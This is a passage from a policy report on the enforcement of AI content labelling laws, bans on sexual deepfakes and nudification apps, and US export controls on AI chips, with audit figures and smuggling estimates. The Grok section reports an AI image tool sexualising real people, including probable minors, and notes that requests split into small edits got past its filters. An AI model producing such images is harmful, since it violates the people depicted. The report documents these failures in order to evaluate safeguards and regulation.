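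Eight of the ten generators from companies that ran their own models had marks, but only 11 of the other 40 did. Many of those 40 were apps and websites built on models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs. Both companies use an open-source watermarking tool with some of their models. Rijsbosch and colleagues found the tool's mark in pictures from six services that didn't disclose it, but couldn't find it in pictures from many other services using these companies' models. A mark can therefore be lost when one company builds on another's model, even if nobody attacks it.

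The EU's marking duty falls on whoever supplies the finished system, such as the app, rather than on the developer of the model inside it. A regulator could more easily supervise a few model developers than hundreds of apps. Of the 40 services that Rijsbosch and colleagues found through search engines and app stores, only three had a provider based in an EU country.

### Platforms before the laws applied

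In autumn 2025 Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, put 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest, the best at labelling images, labelled only 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools. Those failures are hard to blame on incompatible standards, because a company that owns both the generator and the platform doesn't need to agree on a format with anyone else.

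Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

IPTC traced many of the failures to mismatched formats. LinkedIn read Content Credentials but not the older photo metadata that Meta uses, so it labelled everything from Google and OpenAI and missed Meta's content. Pinterest read both kinds but couldn't interpret the more complex version of Content Credentials that Google used. LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised content from two of the three companies, which probably explains their 67% scores. Instagram apparently read only the older metadata.

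IPTC recommends that every generator add both kinds of metadata. The engineering is simple and the formats are public, so these failures are weak evidence of limits in the technology. They arose because each company could choose its own format and nobody was responsible for making sure the next company could read it. A rule can easily solve this sort of problem, as long as it covers the platforms as well as the generators.

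Some labels disappeared for other reasons. In *The Indicator Guide to AI labels* (2025), Mantzarlis describes how saving an AI video to his laptop before uploading it elsewhere removed the metadata that many platforms rely on. A C2PA representative told Indicator that many platforms read Content Credentials but sometimes use them only internally. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* found that only one app told users the video wasn't real.

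Indicator's March audit used mainstream tools from companies that had promised to mark their output. A propagandist would choose a generator that adds no mark or remove the mark first, so labelling rates for deliberately deceptive content are probably much lower.

### What the laws require

China's labelling duties began on 1 September 2025, and the EU's and California's both began on 2 August 2026. They cover different stages in the creation and sharing of a file.

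| | EU AI Act, Article 50 | California AI Transparency Act | China's labelling measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company that supplies the generator | Must mark images, video, audio and text | Must mark images, video and audio if it has over a million monthly users | Must add metadata to everything, and a visible label where the public could be misled |
| Person or organisation that posts the file | Organisations must label deepfakes and some text | No labelling duty | Must declare AI content |
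| Platform that shows the file | No duty merely for hosting other people's posts | Must detect and disclose marks from January 2027 | Must look for marks and other signs of AI, and add labels |

In the EU, generators already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to add marks, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains. Content published before August needs no mark, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026).

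The visible-label rule for text is also narrow. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text* points out that it applies only to published text that informs people about matters of public interest, and not if a person has genuinely reviewed the text and somebody takes legal responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper that takes legal responsibility for an AI-drafted article can therefore run it without a visible label after an editor has checked it, though the software that drafted it still has to add a hidden mark.

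Signing the EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to justify its own methods and may get more questions from the authorities. By 18 November, the European Commission listed 266 signatories, of which 103 had signed the section on marking. Those 103 include Google, OpenAI, Lufthansa and Barcelona's provincial council, but not xAI, Midjourney, Adobe or TikTok. The number of signatories is a poor measure of how much AI-generated content the code covers, because one popular image generator produces far more pictures than an airline.

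The European Union's 2026 amendments to the Act made the Commission's AI Office the sole enforcer for most companies that build systems on their own general-purpose models, and for AI systems that form part of the largest online platforms. National authorities supervise most of the rest, including many of the small apps built on other companies' models, the group that marked its output least in 2025.

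California requires each covered company to offer users a visible label and provide a free public detector, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). Only state authorities can enforce the law, so a person deceived by an unmarked picture can't sue under it. AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* lists the penalty as $5,000 per violation. If each day without a detector counted as one violation, a year without one would cost a company about $1.8 million. A large AI company could easily pay that, so embarrassment may do more than the fine to make companies comply.

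California's rules for the supply chain are better. A company that licenses its generator to others must require them by contract to keep the marking function. If it learns that a customer has disabled the function, it has 96 hours to revoke the licence (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3*). From 2027, websites that offer models for download may not knowingly supply systems that fail to mark their output (Mayer Brown, 2025). These rules address the loss of marking that Rijsbosch and colleagues found when one company built on another's model. The revocation and download rules still depend on somebody noticing the problem, because they apply only to companies that know about it.

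### China's first ten months

China's labelling rules are the best test so far of a law that binds generators, users and platforms together. The rules leave penalties to other laws, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025).

Chinese authorities have enforced the labelling rules in bursts. In February 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, announced that it had removed more than 540,000 pieces of illicit AI content and acted against over 13,000 accounts, according to ChinaTalk's *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem*. In April it punished three platforms for labelling failures. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) lists inquiries, warnings, orders to fix the problem and unspecified penalties for the individuals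 responsible.

In *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), the Oxford China Policy Lab reports that its researcher saw many obviously AI-generated videos without labels on WeChat and the social platform Rednote in early June, after another campaign had begun. An earlier campaign had cleared 960,000 items in two months. Xinhua puts China's output of AI audio and video at more than 2 billion clips in 2025, or over 300 million every two months. Many of those clips presumably had labels, and some of the 960,000 items weren't AI content, so these numbers don't give a detection rate. But they suggest that occasional campaigns can inspect only a tiny part of what people produce.

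Platforms also mislabelled human work as AI-generated. Writers complained that Rednote and Weibo had flagged their work, and some digital artists began to livestream themselves drawing to prove that the art was their own. A platform that lowers its detection threshold to catch more unlabelled AI content will usually flag more human work by mistake. The Oxford China Policy Lab notes that China's technical standard specifies the size of a visible label but not how accurately a platform must detect AI content. As a result, neither the platforms nor the regulator can say exactly what level of failure breaks the rules.

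Commercial incentives explain some of the remaining gaps. ByteDance's video generator Dreamina puts visible watermarks on free users' videos but lets paying customers avoid them. The rules allow a company to omit the visible label if a user asks, provided the company keeps the metadata, makes the user accept responsibility for labelling and retains records for at least six months. ByteDance's overseas service, Seedance 2.0, omits the visible watermark by default, and people in China can reach it through a virtual private network, which is a form of displacement that doesn't require changing companies.

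The Oxford China Policy Lab's evidence comes from case studies and spot checks rather than a counted sample, so it can't be compared with Indicator's percentages. It shows that a duty on platforms is not enough to make unlabelled content rare, though labels might have been much scarcer without the duty.

### What companies did when the duties began

Anthropic's text watermark is the clearest change that followed the EU law. In *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Anthropic says it is adding the watermark to comply with the AI Act. The company applied it worldwide because it had no lasting way to limit the watermark to one region. The law therefore changed how Claude chooses words even for customers outside the law's reach, such as one in Ohio.

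By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* also listed watermarks on older models, including Claude Opus 3. On six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how the model chooses among likely words, which is another way to lose a mark by accident.

Many customers objected. Nemecek and colleagues describe online discussions with thousands of participants, press reports of cancelled subscriptions, and a supposed watermark-removal tool that more than 10,000 people bookmarked within a week, though nobody had published evidence that it worked. Some critics called the watermark useless because anyone could remove it, while others thought it was impossible to remove and feared it would be used for surveillance. Google had been watermarking Gemini's text since 2024 and had drawn far less attention. OpenAI had built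 a text watermark but decided not to release it.

This reaction fits Krueger's argument that careful companies are at a disadvantage unless a rule binds their competitors too. But nobody has published how many people cancelled, so the size of the disadvantage is unknown.

In August, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS examined 13 companies whose generators were popular enough for California's law to apply. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector, and only one of the other six companies' detectors correctly identified every image from its own company's generator. Some of the 13 had committed to marking their content only once the laws applied.

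The results came out on 12 August, ten days after the duties began, so they show early compliance rather than its eventual level. The EU's transition period for existing generators was still running, but California's law had no such period. EBU Spotlight (2026) reported that Meta and TikTok had introduced detectors in recent months. Even so, these companies had plenty of time to prepare, because California enacted its original law in 2024 and then postponed it by seven months.

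### What outsiders can verify

Nemecek and colleagues argue that the main governance failure in the dispute over Claude was that neither side could prove its claims. They sort the claims by who could settle them. Anyone can check the text for hidden characters, and the available checks support Anthropic's statement that there are none. Settling how the watermark affects Claude's own answers would require Anthropic's cooperation, and settling the suspicion about separate customer keys would require an audit.

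They propose five remedies:

1. Companies should release matched answers with and without the watermark, and a detector that reports a score.
2. They should disclose their settings, including how much of their text they leave unmarked.
3. Accredited auditors should inspect how companies manage keys. Companies should also publish their detectors' error rates, and people should be able to dispute a result without relying on the company alone.
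4. Regulators or standards bodies should agree on a common test, with separate results for each language and type of content.
5. Companies should offer a common way to submit a text to all their detectors, without sharing their keys.

A single company can do only the first two on its own. The right to dispute a result may matter most to ordinary people. Anthropic currently offers its text detector only to selected organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and schools, so a student whose teacher has used it can't check the result independently.

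The common interface would be useful but would need careful design, because the chance of a false flag rises with each detector added. Suppose a newspaper checks an unmarked article with ten companies' detectors, each of which wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts. If the errors are independent, there is almost a 10% chance that at least one detector flags the article. With 103 detectors, one for each organisation that has signed the marking section of the EU code, the chance would be about 64%. To keep false flags rare, each detector would have to be much stricter, and would then miss more marked text.

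The claim that outsiders can't verify marks is strongest for text. Indicator and WITNESS could make images and submit them to the companies' own detectors without special access. But since Nemecek and colleagues made their argument, Anthropic has opened its text detector to independent researchers, who can now measure how well Claude's mark survives editing but still can't settle the questions about quality and keys.

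### How much of the change the laws caused

The best evidence that the EU law caused adoption comes from text. California's act doesn't cover text, as the National Law Review notes, so it can't explain Claude's watermark. Anthropic had sold Claude for years without a watermark, added one starting with models launched after the legal deadline, and named the law as its reason. The timing makes it unlikely that Anthropic wanted to add the watermark anyway and blamed the law because the decision was unpopular.

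The case is weaker for images. Most companies with their own models were already marking images in 2025. Platforms improved between October 2025 and March 2026, before either the EU or the Californian duties applied, and YouTube had begun to label AI videos automatically before August, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*. Companies may have been preparing for the laws. They may also have been responding to Indicator's published audits, since a platform that did badly in one had a reason to do better in the next.

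The audits can't separate these explanations because they measured different things. Rijsbosch and colleagues counted marks from 50 generators, Indicator's two platform audits counted labels on posts, and its August census counted and tested detectors. Comparing the 38% of generators with marks in 2025 to the six out of 13 companies with detectors in 2026 would be meaningless. Rijsbosch and colleagues have published their detection software, so somebody could rerun it on the same 50 generators for a proper before-and-after comparison.

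The legal timetable also created a natural experiment. Between 2 August and 2 December 2026, California's law applied to existing image generators with more than a million monthly users, while smaller ones did not yet have to comply with either law. If marking rose much faster among generators just above the threshold than among those just below it, the Californian law would probably be the cause. Smaller companies may have prepared early for December, which would make the law's effect look smaller than it was. Researchers can run a similar test on platforms by posting the same kinds of files before and after January 2027, when California's duty on platforms begins.

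On the evidence so far, the law led at least one major developer, and probably some image companies, to adopt a technical fix that they had not adopted voluntarily. It had not yet led most of the companies in the census to provide a working detector, and the EU rules let platforms ignore the marks that generators must now add.

### Labels and belief

None of these audits measured whether labels change what viewers believe. Labels could make people more sceptical of fakes, but they could also make people trust anything unlabelled. In the report that IPTC summarised, Maurice Jakesch, a computational social scientist, warned that inconsistent labelling "may have unexpected consequences on online trust".

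Viewers learn almost nothing from a missing label when a platform labels few of its AI-generated pictures. If 20 of the 100 pictures in a feed are AI-generated, a platform that labels 14% of AI pictures, Instagram's rate in March, will label about three of them. Of the remaining 97 pictures, 17 are AI-generated, or about 18%, which is close to the original 20%. At LinkedIn's rate of 67%, about 8% of the unlabelled pictures would be AI-generated. A viewer who assumed that unlabelled pictures were authentic would be wrong less often, but would still be fooled by the fakes whose makers had avoided the label.

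Like Content Credentials, labels don't show whether a picture's message is true. An authentic photograph of an old flood can deceive people if the caption gives the wrong date. A useful experiment would therefore show people both true and false posts, label only some of the AI-generated ones, and measure belief in both labelled and unlabelled posts. Platforms could run it on their own users by randomly choosing who sees the labels.

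## Bans and takedown duties for sexual deepfakes compared with image filters

A label does little to help a student whose classmates have made a nude picture of her, because the picture can humiliate her even if everyone knows it is fake. According to *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025), sexual deepfakes often already carry a watermark, an "AI-generated" label or a caption denying that they show the real person. The EU's labelling duties therefore do little to prevent this harm. Companies can instead stop their generators from making such pictures, and governments can ban the tools, punish people who publish the pictures or require platforms to remove them.

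### How image filters work

A provider can use a prompt filter to block requests for nudity. An output filter checks the finished picture before the user sees it, and can compare it with an uploaded photograph to see whether the person is wearing less. The provider can also remove sexual images from the training data. Users can't switch this last protection off, but anyone with an open-weight model can undo it by retraining the model on nude photographs.

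Hash-matching filters recognize copies of a known picture by comparing perceptual hashes, which are short fingerprints that stay nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses the picture. If a victim submits a picture's fingerprint, a platform can block matching uploads. A new deepfake of the same person has a different fingerprint, so these filters don't catch it.

These filters protect people only if the provider chooses to use them. A company that sells a general image editor loses few customers by refusing to undress people, but a "nudification" service, which turns ordinary photographs into nudes, would lose its whole product. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* counts more than 200 such tools, built on open-source models. Making filters cheaper or more accurate won't give their operators a reason to use them.

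### Grok in January 2026

A mainstream provider can also choose weak filters. On 31 December 2025 Elon Musk shared a bikini picture of himself made by Grok, his company xAI's chatbot. According to The Decoder, users of his social network X soon found that Grok would also undress or sexualise women and children in photographs.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok generated between 29 December and 9 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. It classified 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children. Scaled up to all 4.6 million, that gives about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that probably showed children. Sampling error alone means the second figure could be from about 19,000 to 28,000. The nonprofit did not examine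 the original photographs or determine consent, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* points out, so the 3 million is not a count of victims.

X first limited the feature to paying subscribers, on 8 or 9 January. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the separate Grok app still made pictures for free. Lawmakers and victims called the limit "insulting" and "not effective" (Nolan, 2026). By 14 January, authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had acted. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that the company said that day it had stopped Grok on X from editing real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers. The separate app reportedly still edited pictures to undress people.

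The company announced this block less than a week after the first restriction, so it probably hadn't been waiting for a technical breakthrough. It seems to have acted when defending the pictures became too damaging, although the timing can't show whether regulators or bad publicity mattered more. Either kind of pressure works best on a company that has subscribers, offices and a reputation to lose.

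The block did not end the abuse. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected 2 million public conversations with Grok on X between 19 February and 27 March. They could analyse about 50,000 in which Grok generated an image. A language model flagged suspicious cases and a person checked each one. In 1,526 of the analysed conversations (3%), a user asked for a sexualised picture of what appeared to be a real person and Grok complied.

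The drop from 65% to 3% exaggerates the improvement, because the nonprofit counted every sexualised image and Fontana and colleagues used a narrower definition. Many of the requests that still got past the filters were for small changes, such as opening two shirt buttons or making a dress transparent, which can look harmless on their own. Fontana and colleagues therefore want safeguards that check the whole conversation.

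Monitoring accounts would also help. Nine users were responsible for a fifth of the cases, or about 34 each in five weeks. X could have prevented those cases by suspending the nine accounts early, provided their owners didn't open new ones.

### The American takedown duty

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became US law on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Platforms must remove such an image and any copies within 48 hours of a valid request, according to a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) notice in the Hays Post. The FTC enforces this duty, and its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains what victims can do if a platform misses the deadline. A large platform would struggle to find the copies without image matching, so the rule depends partly on a technical fix.

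The best evidence for such a duty is a 2024 audit of X, cited by Fontana and colleagues, that predates the Act. X removed nothing within three weeks when the complaints reported nonconsensual sexual content, but it removed content quickly when they alleged copyright infringement. X evidently had the staff and software to take pictures down. The most likely explanation for the difference is that a platform risks having to pay damages if it ignores a copyright complaint. The audit covered only one platform, but comparing complaints within one company rules out differences in technical ability between companies as the explanation.

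Platforms had until May 2026 to set up a removal process, and the FTC then sent warning letters to a dozen websites. It is too early to judge the duty's effect on removal times, but repeating the 2024 audit could measure it.

Even a platform that meets its takedown deadline acts only after a victim has found the picture and reported it. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, 46 of them women. That count includes eight women in manipulated pictures that were still online, but also members whose portrait or biography, for example, appeared on a page beside a link to a nudification tool. Shultz and colleagues say most of the harm is on small, often offshore sites, whose operators have less to fear from the FTC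 than X does.

### The closure of MrDeepfakes

The House of Representatives passed the Act on 28 April 2025. A week later MrDeepfakes, a site with more than 650,000 users, shut down. Its operators said a "critical service provider" had withdrawn service. Nobody has confirmed that the Act was the reason.

In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied three other forums. They used posts about other kinds of pornography to predict how much people would have posted in the deepfake sections without these two events. To see how unusual the change in the deepfake sections was, they repeated the calculation for each of the other sections as if the events had affected it instead.

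| Forum section | Weekly posts compared with the prediction | Rank of the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Website A, deepfakes | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, fakes | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, celebrities | −65 | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

The 4chan result is the weakest statistically, because any one of ten sections has a one-in-ten chance of ranking first by luck, and because the forum had been offline for 11 days just before the House vote. In a sample of 1,000 threads there, 86% opened with a request for a sexual deepfake, often of a girlfriend, coworker or classmate.

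Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the events mainly moved the activity elsewhere. MrDeepfakes itself opened a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum, so such a move has a precedent. But MrDeepfakes averaged only about 130 posts a week over its seven years. Unless it was much busier at the end, its former users can't account for 737 extra posts a week on Website A alone, and the rise there had already begun in March.

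Better AI tools may explain much of the growth. They would increase the number of deepfakes but not the other pornography used for comparison, so the study can't separate their effect from the law's. It is therefore weak evidence that the law and the closure caused the increase, but good evidence that they did not cause a large fall in deepfakes on these forums. The data end in September 2025, well before the removal duty took effect, so they test the threat of a law more than its enforcement.

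### The first day of the EU ban

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned the sale and use of AI systems that make realistic sexual or intimate material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The wording, quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), covers images, video and audio. Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The ban applies to the tool itself, so in principle it works before anyone has made a picture.

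*EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that providers may not put a system on the EU market without adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection. The ban therefore requires providers of general image generators to install filters, and it comes close to ordering nudification services to shut down. This is because software can't check consent, so the only reliable filter would block every request to undress someone.

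Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reports that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban began. The sites had received more than 38 million visits in October, 6.3 million of them from the EU. Their main precaution was to ask users to confirm that they had consent.

Mantzarlis also describes a test of ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a person. None rejected the picture because of its content, eight began to undress the person without payment, and six displayed a nude for free. The test shows that the sites had no effective nudity filter, but it does not prove that they broke the ban, which protects identifiable people. A tester who uploaded a stranger's photograph to prove a breach would be committing the abuse. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators either get full access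 to how the sites process photographs or allow tests with pictures people have donated for the purpose.

The one site that seemed to have gone was governed by Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). That fits the idea that fines mainly deter operators whom the authorities can reach, but one site on one day is very weak evidence. The authorities also weren't fully ready. Austria had not yet named an enforcement body, according to Grüne (2026), the country's Green party, and the European Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

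It is much too early to call the ban a failure. A fair test would compare visits from inside and outside the EU over the next year, and would count new sites too, so that a site that has only changed its web address isn't recorded as closed. Victims may not have to wait for officials to act, since the Commission says individuals can enforce the ban directly in court.

### Hosts, app stores and payment firms

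An operator who ignores a fine still needs customers to find the site, reach it and pay. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites an Indicator audit of 85 nudification sites, in which Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 and Google provided sign-in for 53. A rule for these suppliers would only need to cover a few companies.

So far officials have mostly sent requests and questions to the companies that deepfake services depend on. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general wrote to Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and other payment firms, urging them to cut off sellers of sexual deepfakes. On the day the EU ban began, the European Commission sent formal questions to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about the spread of nudification apps. Mantzarlis found that the leading sites still relied on Cloudflare and Google, and that Meta still ran ads for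 the platform behind one of them.

Losing a supplier can close a site, as happened with MrDeepfakes, but other businesses and promoters adapt. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) examined 3,683 Reddit posts that mentioned commercial nudification apps. Mentions of one app fell after changes to terms of service in October 2025, but most of the ten busiest promoters shared referral links for more than one app, so they had other apps to advertise. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note that Civitai, a site for sharing AI models, turned to cryptocurrency after mainstream payment processors withdrew.

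By cutting off sellers, payment firms might still hurt the trade more than a fine would. The free nudes are presumably there to sell paid pictures and videos, and many casual customers won't bother with cryptocurrency. Visit counts don't show how much the sites earn, but payment firms could publish how many sellers they cut off and how much those sellers had been taking in.

Some users don't need a dedicated nudification site. At least two of the sites Mantzarlis examined sent photographs to a model labelled Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba that a skilled user could run privately. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) found that 4chan users share links to general tools such as Grok and Meta AI as well as to dedicated sites. If governments closed the dedicated sites, some customers would try the mainstream generator with the weakest filter, so a ban would make the filters on mainstream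 generators more important.

### False claims and excessive removal

Critics of takedown duties worry that people will use them to remove lawful material. A politician could report an embarrassing but authentic photograph, or a rival could report consensual images of an adult performer. The platform has 48 hours to decide. It risks a penalty for leaving an illegal picture up but usually only a complaint for removing a legal one, so it has a reason to remove reported pictures before checking them carefully.

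The formal requirements for a takedown request only modestly hinder false claims. Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)* requires a signature, the location of the picture, contact details and a good-faith statement that its publication was nonconsensual. These make anonymous mass complaints harder, but a determined liar can supply them all. A platform that acts quickly under legal pressure, as X did with copyright removals, may also act quickly on false claims.

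For most private nudes, speed is worth some mistakes. A platform can restore a picture it removed wrongly, but it can't recall the copies people made while a real victim's picture stayed online. The argument is weaker for a news photograph in the week before an election. Lawmakers could reduce the harm from wrongful removals by giving the person who posted a picture a quick appeal and penalising knowingly false claims. If platforms also published how many removals they reversed, people could judge how common wrongful removals are.

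Badly drafted bans raise a similar problem. In July 2026 xAI sued to block a Minnesota law against nudification technology. Mike Masnick of the technology site Techdirt, who thinks people should shun both Grok and these apps, argued that the law was far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. Filters also block innocent pictures, often without any appeal. But a company can correct a bad filter in days, whereas legislators may need years to replace a law that a court strikes down.

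## The enforcement record of controls on access to computing power

Export controls are easier to correct than most laws because an agency can rewrite them without a legislative vote. The United States has often revised its controls on AI chips after chip makers, smugglers or cloud customers found a way around them. The controls apply earlier than a nudity filter or a takedown duty, before anyone has trained or run a model. Researchers have also tried several times to estimate how much gets past them, which nobody has yet done for labelling laws or deepfake bans.

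### Thresholds, licences and checks on buyers

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The main threshold has been 4,800 since October 2023. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

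Exporting a chip above the threshold to China requires a licence. The seller also has to find out who the buyer is, who owns it and where the chips will go. In May 2026 the Bureau confirmed that exports to a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country also need a licence (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

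Smugglers exploit how little the seller knows. Suppose a new company in Malaysia orders 500 servers for a data centre there. Its papers are in order and the servers arrive, but a month later a broker repacks them for China. The seller may have met every formal requirement, and only someone who visits the data centre and counts the servers will notice that they are gone. Even a visit may not help if the visitor is looking for something else. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed study of chip smuggling, describes a $120 million order by a Chinese appliance company that was large enough to trigger an Nvidia inspection. The inspectors were checking that the equipment was properly installed, and Epoch counts the order's 2,400 chips among those smuggled.

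### Four years of revisions

| Date | US action | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Licences for chips that combine fast arithmetic with fast connections to other chips | Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower connections |
| October 2023 | Stricter limits that covered both of those chips | Nvidia sold China the H20, which had much slower arithmetic |
| January 2025 | Worldwide licensing under the AI Diffusion Rule | The next administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule |
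| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | The United States lifted the restriction in July, and China then restricted H20 imports |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for chips such as Nvidia's H200 | Orders were still in regulatory limbo that spring |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips in foreign data centres that rent heavily to Chinese companies, and for exports to five more countries | Existing rental services have until February 2027 to get a licence |

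A published threshold lets a company design a chip that falls just below it. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in a single year. One badly chosen threshold thus let through the computing power of about 155,000 H100s, about as much as Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought in during all of 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap a year after the first rule.

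The H20 exposed a different weakness in the controls. Its arithmetic was only about 15% as fast as that of Nvidia's H200, but it had unusually fast memory, which matters a great deal when a model is answering questions. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, and argues that the chip may be better than an H100 for running models. Officials had measured arithmetic speed, which mattered most for training, just as companies began to need more chips for running models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) addressed this in January, when it limited both TPP and memory speed in the conditions for selling chips such as the H200 to China.

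### Chips that customers rent

A Chinese company can use chips without importing them by renting time on them in a Malaysian data centre and sending its data there over the internet. The law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the Bureau had held since 2009 that providing computing power this way was not an export. A data centre could therefore rent chips to a customer it could not have sold them to.

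This gap may have been bigger than the smuggling. ChinaTalk estimates the computing power available to Chinese companies as follows:

| Source | H100-equivalents | Share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 32% |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 16% |

The rental figure is the least certain, with a 90% range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. This seems too pessimistic, because chips that train a model together mostly exchange data with each other inside the data centre, so the delay between there and Beijing should matter little. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief from the Washington think tank IAPS, cites reports of 670,000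 rented H100-equivalents, which would increase China's computing power by about 60%.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed part of the gap on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre that will rent a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A data centre that later starts renting to such companies also needs a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses what an online shop displays.

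Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for a significant amount of computing power at a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, about 760 H100s, in a single data centre or a group of linked ones. The law firm suggests that operators consider whether to separate their Chinese customers' computing from everyone else's. A Chinese developer might rent just under the limit from several unconnected companies, although training one model across them would be slow and awkward.

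A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Bureau clear authority over remote access to controlled chips. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, and PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* still listed it there in August. There has been no sign of a Senate vote since.

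The bill still matters even though the Bureau has acted without it, because someone challenging the November rule in court could quote the Bureau's earlier opinions. The bill's scope also matters. IAPS points out that the Senate version covers customers who rent bare machines, but not those who train a model through a service that manages the machines for them. The House version is broad enough that it might also let the Bureau control access to American AI models.

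The November rule targets data centres overseas, since a chip that stays in the United States is not exported. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes a separate bill that would let American cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Reporting would be voluntary, so the companies that check their customers least would probably report least.

### How Epoch estimated the smuggling

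Epoch's estimate covers chips physically moved into China up to the end of 2025. It starts from 12 alleged cases in indictments and press investigations, ranging from a student with six chips to a scheme involving about 80,000. Together, the cases involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents.

Because some of the allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China, Epoch assumed that the reports were about 80% accurate overall and gave the two biggest cases their own wide ranges. It then divided the result by its estimate of the share of all smuggling that had become public, which had a median of about 25%.

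A simplified version of Epoch's calculation uses the midpoint of each range. The largest case, involving the server maker Super Micro, accounts for 141,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch assumed that between half and all of these reached China, which gives a midpoint of about 106,000. The second, involving the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, accounts for 111,000. Epoch's range runs from none to all of them, so the midpoint is about 55,000. The other ten cases add 30,000, for a total of about 191,000. Taking 80% of that leaves 153,000, and dividing by 25% gives about 610,000. Epoch's own median is 530,000 because it ran a simulation that drew many random values from each range.

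The result depends most on the assumed detection rate, so the next table repeats the calculation with other rates. The last column uses the roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents that China had bought legally or made itself, based on Epoch's figures.

| Share of smuggling detected | Smuggled H100-equivalents | Share of China's computing power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1,530,000 | 56% |
| 25% | 610,000 | 34% |
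| 50% | 310,000 | 20% |
| 80% | 190,000 | 14% |

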